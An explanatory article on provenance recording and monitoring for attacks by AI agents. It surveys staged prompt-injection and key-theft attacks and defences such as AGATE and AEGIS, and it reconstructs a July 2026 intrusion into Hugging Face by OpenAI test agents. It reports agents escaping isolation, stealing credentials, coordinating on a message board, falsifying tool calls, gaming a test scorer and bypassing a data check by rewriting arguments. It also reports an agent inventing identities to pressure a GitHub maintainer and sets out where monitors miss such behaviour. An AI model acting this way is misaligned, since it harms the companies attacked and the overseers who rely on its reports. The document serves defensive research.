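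The researchers compared several defences on four staged attacks of this kind. Network leak prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two, while a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. The researchers built these tools themselves, so commercial products might do better.

Human insiders present a similar problem. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, describes a long line of research that models each employee's habits and flags departures from them. These models are hard to use because insiders try to look normal, and a model trained at one company rarely works well at another. Agents vary their work from request to request, and they also lack some human limits. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that traditional insider threats depend on human motivation and limited attention, whereas a misdirected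 agent can keep working under valid credentials for long periods.

Agents are easier to check than employees in one respect, because an agent receives its task as text, while much of what an employee is allowed to do is set by custom or conversation. If the software saves that text, an investigator can compare it with what the agent did.

### A requested backup or a theft

Suppose a program started by an agent reads every file in the user's home folder, including id_rsa, and uploads the files to a cloud storage company. The graph shows all of this within seconds, but it would look the same whether the user had asked for a backup or a hidden instruction had told the agent to copy the files to an attacker's account at that company. The kernel records the company's address but not the account name, which is inside the encrypted traffic. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) notes, in a comparison with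 malware, that uploading to a cloud folder could be exfiltration or backup.

To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the account name, its owner and the user's request. Even these may not be enough if the user is the thief, because the upload would then match the request. The investigator would have to judge the upload by the employer's rules about copying files.

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested how well fixed rules classify actions that look alike. Adding hand-written rules raised accuracy from 48% to 56% on a test set of agent actions. Accuracy did not change in three categories where the verdict depends mainly on purpose or context: database actions (29%), software dependencies (50%) and monitoring (59%). Four language models judged the same actions with about 84% to 85% accuracy.

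Yang concludes that no number of rules can separate such actions. This seems too strong, because by Yang's account the verdict can depend on the destination, and a list of approved destinations is a rule. But such a list would not help in the backup example, where both copies go to the same company.

### Harmless until the last step

*ChainWatch* (2026) describes a bank fraud made up of four permitted requests: check the balance, list the saved payees, add a new payee and transfer money. A customer paying a new builder would make the same requests. Because fraud is so rare, an alarm after the third request would nearly always be false. Waiting for the fourth would help explain the loss, but the alarm would come too late to prevent it.

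A defence therefore has to act by what *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) calls the last intervention point, the first step after which nobody can prevent the attack. In the config.pdf attack this is e8, when the key leaves the machine. The script read the key two seconds earlier, so a live system would have had that long to stop the key from leaving.

Provenance can help before the last step if the record includes where the payee's account number came from. A number the user typed is much less suspicious than one the agent found in an email. This check needs the agent trace, because the local kernel's record would show only encrypted exchanges with the bank.

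### The plan and the executed steps

A provenance graph records only the part of a plan that the agent has carried out so far, so an analyst has to infer the rest. For instance, the code added to sqldump.sh might look for a private key and, if there is none, try again the next day. On a machine without a key, the graph would show only a script that looked for a missing file. A harmful chain can also occur without a harmful plan, as when the overeager agent deleted .env.old.

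Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that monitors should read the prompt instead of relying on the log. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the prompt, E the execution and L the log. If each depends only on the one before it, they form a chain,

G → P → E → L,

and a standard result in information theory gives

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L).

Here I(G; P) is the mutual information between the goal and the prompt, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The log can't contain more information about the goal than the prompt does.

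The result holds only if the goal affects the log solely through the prompt. In the config.pdf attack, the attacker's goal entered through a document, so P would have to include everything the model read. Even when the inequality holds, the goal may be hard to recognise in the prompt. Azarafrooz cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an agent that it was doing authorised security testing. The agent then carried out about 80% to 90% of the intrusion. An analyst might have found the deception easier to recognise from the agent's actions on real companies' networks than from the prompts. An analyst also can't tell from the prompt whether the harm occurred.

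### One plan divided among several agents

The config.pdf attack is divided among three agents. Because they work on the same machine, the graph connects their parts as soon as one agent reads or runs a file that another has written. The graph lacks this connection if the parts are combined somewhere without a recorder, such as the attacker's own computer.

*Magnet* (2026) examines attackers who split a harmful project into tasks for separate agent sessions. A monitor cannot reliably identify any single output as harmful when an agent produces it, because the output's significance depends on what the same person obtains in later sessions. The monitor would need to link requests from the same person and keep a record of them over time.

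Giving a language model all the messages may not be enough for it to detect an attack spread across sessions. Azarafrooz tested one monitor that judged each session separately and another that read every message in order. Both had about half the recall on a test set of attacks designed to be visible only across sessions as on a set of attacks diluted by other traffic. A monitor that kept only the 50 most significant messages did better on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios, and all the monitors used models from one company.

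An attack split into parts can be easy to detect if the parts look odd. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) hid four encrypted pieces of a program in the outputs of tools that several agents used. After the agents had finished, a separate program assembled the pieces and ran the result. Their detector raised almost no alarms before the first piece appeared. After that, it flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, typically with 12 steps still to go. It raised false alarms on about 1% of runs that contained no pieces.

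That would leave time to stop nearly every such attack. But the detector relied heavily on the length and randomness of the encrypted text, and reacted later when the researchers removed those clues. It also read agent traces, so the results do not show how early a graph of system events would reveal the attack.

### Harm done in text

Some harmful actions consist only of messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber security test in which agents had permission to use the internet. One agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, then invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

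System events could show that the agent had connected to GitHub, when, and how much data it sent, but they would look much the same whether its message was honest or deceptive. The behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July only because traffic was leaving through Tor, the anonymity network. General network monitoring might have missed it if the agent had used an ordinary connection. The team then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, with software and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

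The text was also not enough to establish the agent's intent. AISI is confident that the agent's actions exceeded the test's scope, but it is not confident about when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional.

### AGATE: who gave permission and where the data came from

MAScope checks an agent's actions against the user's request, but documents can contain claims that the user has approved something. AGATE (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts permission only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the user gives through the agent's software, so text in a document never counts as permission. Each approval covers one tool with exact arguments and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

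AGATE separately checks where the data in a tool call came from. It stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of what the agent reads and looks for matches in outgoing calls. In the paper's opening example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value, which is really a server credential, from a file into a public internet address record. Even if the agent is allowed to read the file and update the record, AGATE is designed so that it can block the transfer because of the value's origin. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar attack only without AGATE, so they have not shown that AGATE would stop the attack in the example.

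The paper's 153 attack-chain records are attacks that the researchers tried, including some that the agents refused, so they should not be read as detections. Most of the evidence on AGATE's behaviour comes from 12 scenarios with simulated business tools. When the operator permitted 22 tools, AGATE issued 28 denials, 5 of them for lack of permission. When the operator permitted none, it issued 19, 11 of them for lack of permission. These figures do not show how many attacks AGATE prevented, since one attack can lead to several denials.

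In one scenario, an agent cleaning up a mailbox got around the data check. It found a forged approval for permanent deletion, and AGATE denied a call because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. Paraphrasing or translating text could defeat the matching in the same way. The design includes decoding disguised data, but the tests did not cover it.

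AGATE also issued eight denials across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. According to Zhang and colleagues, five blocked legitimate reuse of content, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The first seven therefore seem to have been mistakes from the user's point of view. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed because of the denials.

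AGATE is meant to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides the steps, but its paper does not show that it does. Because AGATE checks only tool calls, it could check the executor agent's request to run sqldump.sh but would probably not detect the script reading id_rsa.

### Behavioural attestation

AEGIS, the system from Li, Niu and colleagues, works at the level where that read is visible. Before an agent starts, AEGIS gives it a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data its task allows. An eBPF recorder monitors six system calls on each machine and sends a signed report every second to a central program, which compares the report with the profile. AEGIS can slow the agent down, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious a violation is. The researchers call this behavioural attestation.

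The central program also raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards. This could reveal an attack split between agents, but agents also share files in ordinary teamwork, so the profile has to state which agents may do so.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of staged attack in three trials each, with a median delay of about half a second. Detection seems to depend on having a rule that suits each attack. In a separate simulation, removing any one of four specialised checks caused AEGIS to miss one attack, and a profile that covered only file paths caught none.

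AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six simulated workflows. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a low false alarm rate.

In the config.pdf example, a profile that excluded id_rsa would let AEGIS report e7 within about a second, before the key left at e8. If the script had sent the key immediately, the report would probably have come too late. In the tests, the attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, and an SSH private key can be as short as about 400 bytes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot flag an action that the profile mistakenly permits.

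### Monitoring against expected steps

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's work with a list of steps that a policy requires. It describes a design but no working system or experiments. Its main contribution is to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something did not happen.

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any script an agent has changed before another agent runs it. For sqldump.sh, the design would give one of four results:

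- **Observed:** the record contains a valid approval.
- **Unobserved:** the approval recorder was working, but the record contains no approval.
- **Violated:** the record shows that the rule was broken, for example because a reviewer rejected the change and the executor agent ran the script anyway.
- **Unknown:** the recorder was down, or the available records leave the matter unresolved.

Even "unobserved" does not prove that nobody approved the script, since a manager could have approved it by phone. A violation does not prove malicious intent either. This caution would make the findings more reliable as evidence, but a harmful action that breaks no rule would still go unnoticed.

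An agent could plant instructions in a file for a language model that monitors the agent, so Brömme's design gives such a model no control over the rules, the stored evidence or the response.

### Whether a request can serve as a specification

All three proposals need a statement of what the agent may do, and a user's request is often too vague to provide one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Agents also seem poor at inferring such limits. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in one test, removing the explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification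 when the constraints were unclear.

A language model could turn the request into precise rules, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent's own model writes the rules, a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself more authority. There is also no direct way to check that the rules match an ambiguous request, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

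One approach is to write the rules before the agent has read anything untrustworthy. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) proposes a separate planner that sees only the user's request and a list of tools, and writes the rules as a graph. A second graph records what the agent did, and the system compares the two. Isolating the planner protects the rules from manipulation but does not make the user's request any clearer.

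The planner also has to receive the user's actual words. Some agent programs summarise long conversations and present the summary as if the user had written it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that rules based on such summaries permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one method of writing rules and 59% with another, while rules based on the user's own words never permitted it.

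Another approach is to refuse any action the rules don't clearly allow unless the user approves it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that most mistakes in interpreting a request would then lead to extra approval requests instead of security breaches. This is a sensible default for payments and deletions, but someone who receives dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them.

A vague request can also rule out many actions. "Handle my travel" sets no price limit, but it gives an agent no reason to open an SSH key. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes determining an agent's permissions when it receives a task and withholding credentials the task doesn't need. However, relevance to the task is not enough to grant permission, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes in discussing one such check. A first-class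 ticket is relevant to travel, but the user may not have wanted one.

The config.pdf attack is difficult for this approach because the user's request covers updating a script from a document. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* treats harm from a source the user chose to trust as out of scope. Rules derived from the request might therefore allow the malicious edit. They could still forbid the script from reading id_rsa, unless the script normally needs to log in to another machine.

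## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. In July 2026, AI agents carried out a real one against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At least four groups have since reconstructed parts of it from different records, and together they recovered a detailed history of the agents' actions. But Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack, and the later accounts differ on the agents' goals.

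OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws on a set of test tasks named ExploitGym. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but from 8 July some of them reached the internet. There they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and other services, and took over a third party's test environment to use as a base. On 11 July they used malicious datasets to break into Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines, then spread to other internal systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve their tasks.

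### Hugging Face's record of 17,613 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary at length. According to the summary, investigators reconstructed the attack using some of the agents' logs, which they had retrieved from the third-party environment while stopping it. They matched the log entries to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the tests, then correlated them with Hugging Face's own logs from its API and dataset-processing machines.

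The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), groups the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters and divides the attack into nine phases. Neither the summary nor the replay explains how the actions were clustered. This matters because merging everything that ran in one environment could combine the work of several agents, whereas merging repeated commands would lose little information.

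noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The first two days, before the malicious datasets, account for 28% of the total. Most of those actions probably took place on machines that Hugging Face did not own, so its own logs would have missed the early part of the attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts the agents' time inside the company's infrastructure at about two and a half days, out of four and a half days in the whole record. Since investigators retrieved only some of the agents' logs, 17,613 is a minimum.

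Language models helped detect and reconstruct the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a model sorts the company's security alerts, and correlating those alerts exposed the intrusion. Analysis agents then read the attack log, built a timeline, listed the affected credentials, and separated real damage from decoys. Commercial models had refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

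Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. That describes the first analysis, since the detailed timeline appeared 11 days after the disclosure. The model also helped decode data that the agents had encrypted and split up. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Forkast also reports a fourfold increase. The relevant traffic had been in the logs from the start, but nobody could read it. These accounts give no error rate for the model's work, so it is hard to say how many of the 17,613 actions it misinterpreted.

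### Tracing messages between agents

OpenAI let outside researchers examine a record that Hugging Face did not have. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board.

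They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To work out how it developed, they traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. For example, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, a third set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of others then switched to the attack.

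Each message in this chain works like a file that one process writes and another reads. But the evidence of influence is stronger than for an ordinary edge, because the transcripts often contain the agent's reaction to a message just before it changed course. The researchers also did a small forward trace. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to one coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

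The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To test for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Hugging Face's published summary gives no comparable estimate for its own record.

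At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls or results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. This is direct evidence that an agent trace is less reliable than a record the agent can't alter.

The transcripts were too long for the researchers to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at a cost of about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, the model's account did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They caught some of its errors and expect that others remain.

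### Evidence in public repositories

The agents also left evidence in public Hugging Face repositories, where they stored tools and stolen data. The security company HiddenLayer found two of these repositories during the attack. Its account, published as sponsored content by SC Media (2026), lists 544 objects, 510 of which the company retrieved. The upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the period in Hugging Face's timeline, but they include the phase in which the agents gained wider access.

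These files show what the tools could do and when the agents uploaded them, but not every command that ran. An agent may have used a tool well before or after uploading it. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at around 01:30, probably because something external had ended their runs. That may be why the uploads stopped, although neither group makes this connection.

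### Coordination and motive

| Evidence | What it showed about coordination | What it suggested about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs and the recovered agent logs | Thousands of actions across many short-lived environments | To steal the test solutions |
| Agents' messages and transcripts | About 1,200 agents on the board, with about 700 in the attack | Mainly to learn how the tests were scored |
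| Public repositories | Several tools for the same job | To pass the test, though the tools could do far more |

Hugging Face's summary and SC Media's article both refer to "the agent", as if one had carried out the whole attack. The files, however, included four separate systems for controlling hijacked machines and three routes to full control of a host. A single agent could have built all of these, but many agents working in parallel is a simpler explanation. This would be only a guess from the files alone, but the messages support it.

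The accounts of motive agree that the agents wanted to pass the tests, but Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out the expected answers and considered their tasks impossible to solve as intended. In their written reasoning, these agents assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about that program. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The attack therefore seems to have depended on a mistaken assumption. System events can't reveal that assumption, because an agent looking for clues would open much the same files as one looking for solutions.

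The public files also left the motive unclear. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the tests, which supports the narrow motive. But others listed everything in a cloud account or looked through stored disk copies, and HiddenLayer concluded that, judging by the toolkit alone, the attacker could have had much broader aims.

System events also record little about agents that declined to take part. A reader comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and stayed out, a refusal visible only in the transcript.

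Even with the transcripts, the researchers could not directly test a message's influence by rerunning an agent without that message, because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

### How two investigations became one

For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence without knowing that the parts belonged together. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity by its own agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

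Investigators connected the two records by comparing identifiers by hand, much as a program merges two nodes that share an identifier. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because HiddenLayer found that some stolen credentials were in public repositories during the attack, where anyone could have copied them. The server name and storage account made a coincidence much less likely.

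The companies' clocks or definitions may also differ. noze gives 22:43 UTC on 11 July for the theft of a credential that opened several internal clusters. OpenAI puts what appears to be the same step at "shortly before midnight". A difference of up to an hour or so doesn't change the overall story, but it could reverse the apparent order of two steps minutes apart.

### Alerts that did not stop the attack

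Both companies had relevant alerts before the attack ended. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning its research network. Staff linked the scanning to ExploitGym and to an earlier message board, but decided the tests could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to take the affected service offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

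Several security tools at Hugging Face produced alerts, but according to noze the company did not raise their priority or connect them early enough. Hugging Face says that correlating alerts exposed the attack, which is consistent with noze's account if the correlation came late. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

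Elastic, a security vendor, has mapped its existing detection rules to the attack and says they already cover several stages, though it does not claim complete coverage. The mapping is untested and based on public descriptions rather than Hugging Face's data, so it can't show which rules would have raised an alarm or how many false alarms they would have produced. More alerts might not have helped much anyway, since both companies already had some and did not act on them in time.

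### Whether this was a provenance graph

Nobody appears to have run a provenance recorder during the attack, so this comparison is inferred from the published accounts. Hugging Face's result is closer to a timeline than to a graph of recorded system events. Its replay shows the agent reaching one system after another, and analysts or a language model probably inferred many of the links from timestamps and matching text. The graph of traced messages is closer to a provenance graph, but its nodes are agents and messages, and the tracing relied on agent traces.

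Whole-system provenance on Hugging Face's machines could have linked a malicious dataset to the process that loaded it, that process to the commands it started, and those commands to the files they read. Investigators could then have seen which credential files a process had opened without decoding the agents' data, although a secret taken from memory might not leave a file-open event. On OpenAI's machines, a protected recorder could have shown which commands actually ran when transcripts contained falsified tool calls.

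A complete record could also have strengthened findings that something did not happen. In a separate part of the incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package service with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run the replacement. A forward trace from the replacement through a complete record could have provided good evidence that none had.

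According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches in its source code, while OpenAI describes a change to a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. Both accounts could be true if the review covered only branches that still existed. A log of branch creations and deletions would settle the question.

### Where the chain would still break

Judging from the published accounts, a trace from one of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face's files would have had several gaps even if every company had used a recorder.

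| Part of the path | Who could record it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test machines | OpenAI | Some agents gained administrator rights and could have altered a local recorder |
| The shared package service | OpenAI | One server handled requests from many agents |
| The third-party test environment | The customer who ran it | The agents controlled it, and Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs |
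| Public web services | Their operators | No common identifier connects a request to the agent behind it |
| Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Actions with stolen credentials can look like the work of a legitimate service |

The package service, which hosted the message board, would have caused a dependency explosion. If the graph treated the board as one object, each of the 1,200 agents could appear to depend on all the others, creating about 1.4 million possible links. BackTracker's rules would probably have produced the opposite error. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, and BackTracker does not count adding a name to a directory as influence, so it could have missed the main channel through which the agents coordinated. A useful recorder would have had to treat each request to the server as a separate unit and each message as a separate object.

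CamFlow's method of matching packets between two machines would not have been enough either. A web service that relays a request opens a new connection and sends new packets. Investigators could link the two connections only if the service passed on an identifier or they matched the contents afterwards. In this attack, commands and results also passed through public datasets on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could connect an upload to a later download if it logged the exact version of the file, but it could trace the upload only to an account and a network address. It would need OpenAI's records to identify which of hundreds of agents was responsible.

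Access to those records depends partly on permission. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account goes back to May, when agents in training first left notes for one another in the package service. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without explanation.

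The earlier events matter because they may have influenced the later agents through training. OpenAI erased the old message board on 6 July, and agents created new ones two days later. OpenAI says it trained its internal research model while agents were using the earlier board. The model may have learned the habit of using message boards then, or the agents may have come up with the idea independently. The transcript of the agent that started the main board shows it working out the idea as it explored the service, which fits either explanation.

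A provenance graph could link old transcripts to the finished model through a training process, but it would link everything else in the training data in the same way. To find out whether the earlier board mattered, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without those transcripts and test it in the same situation.
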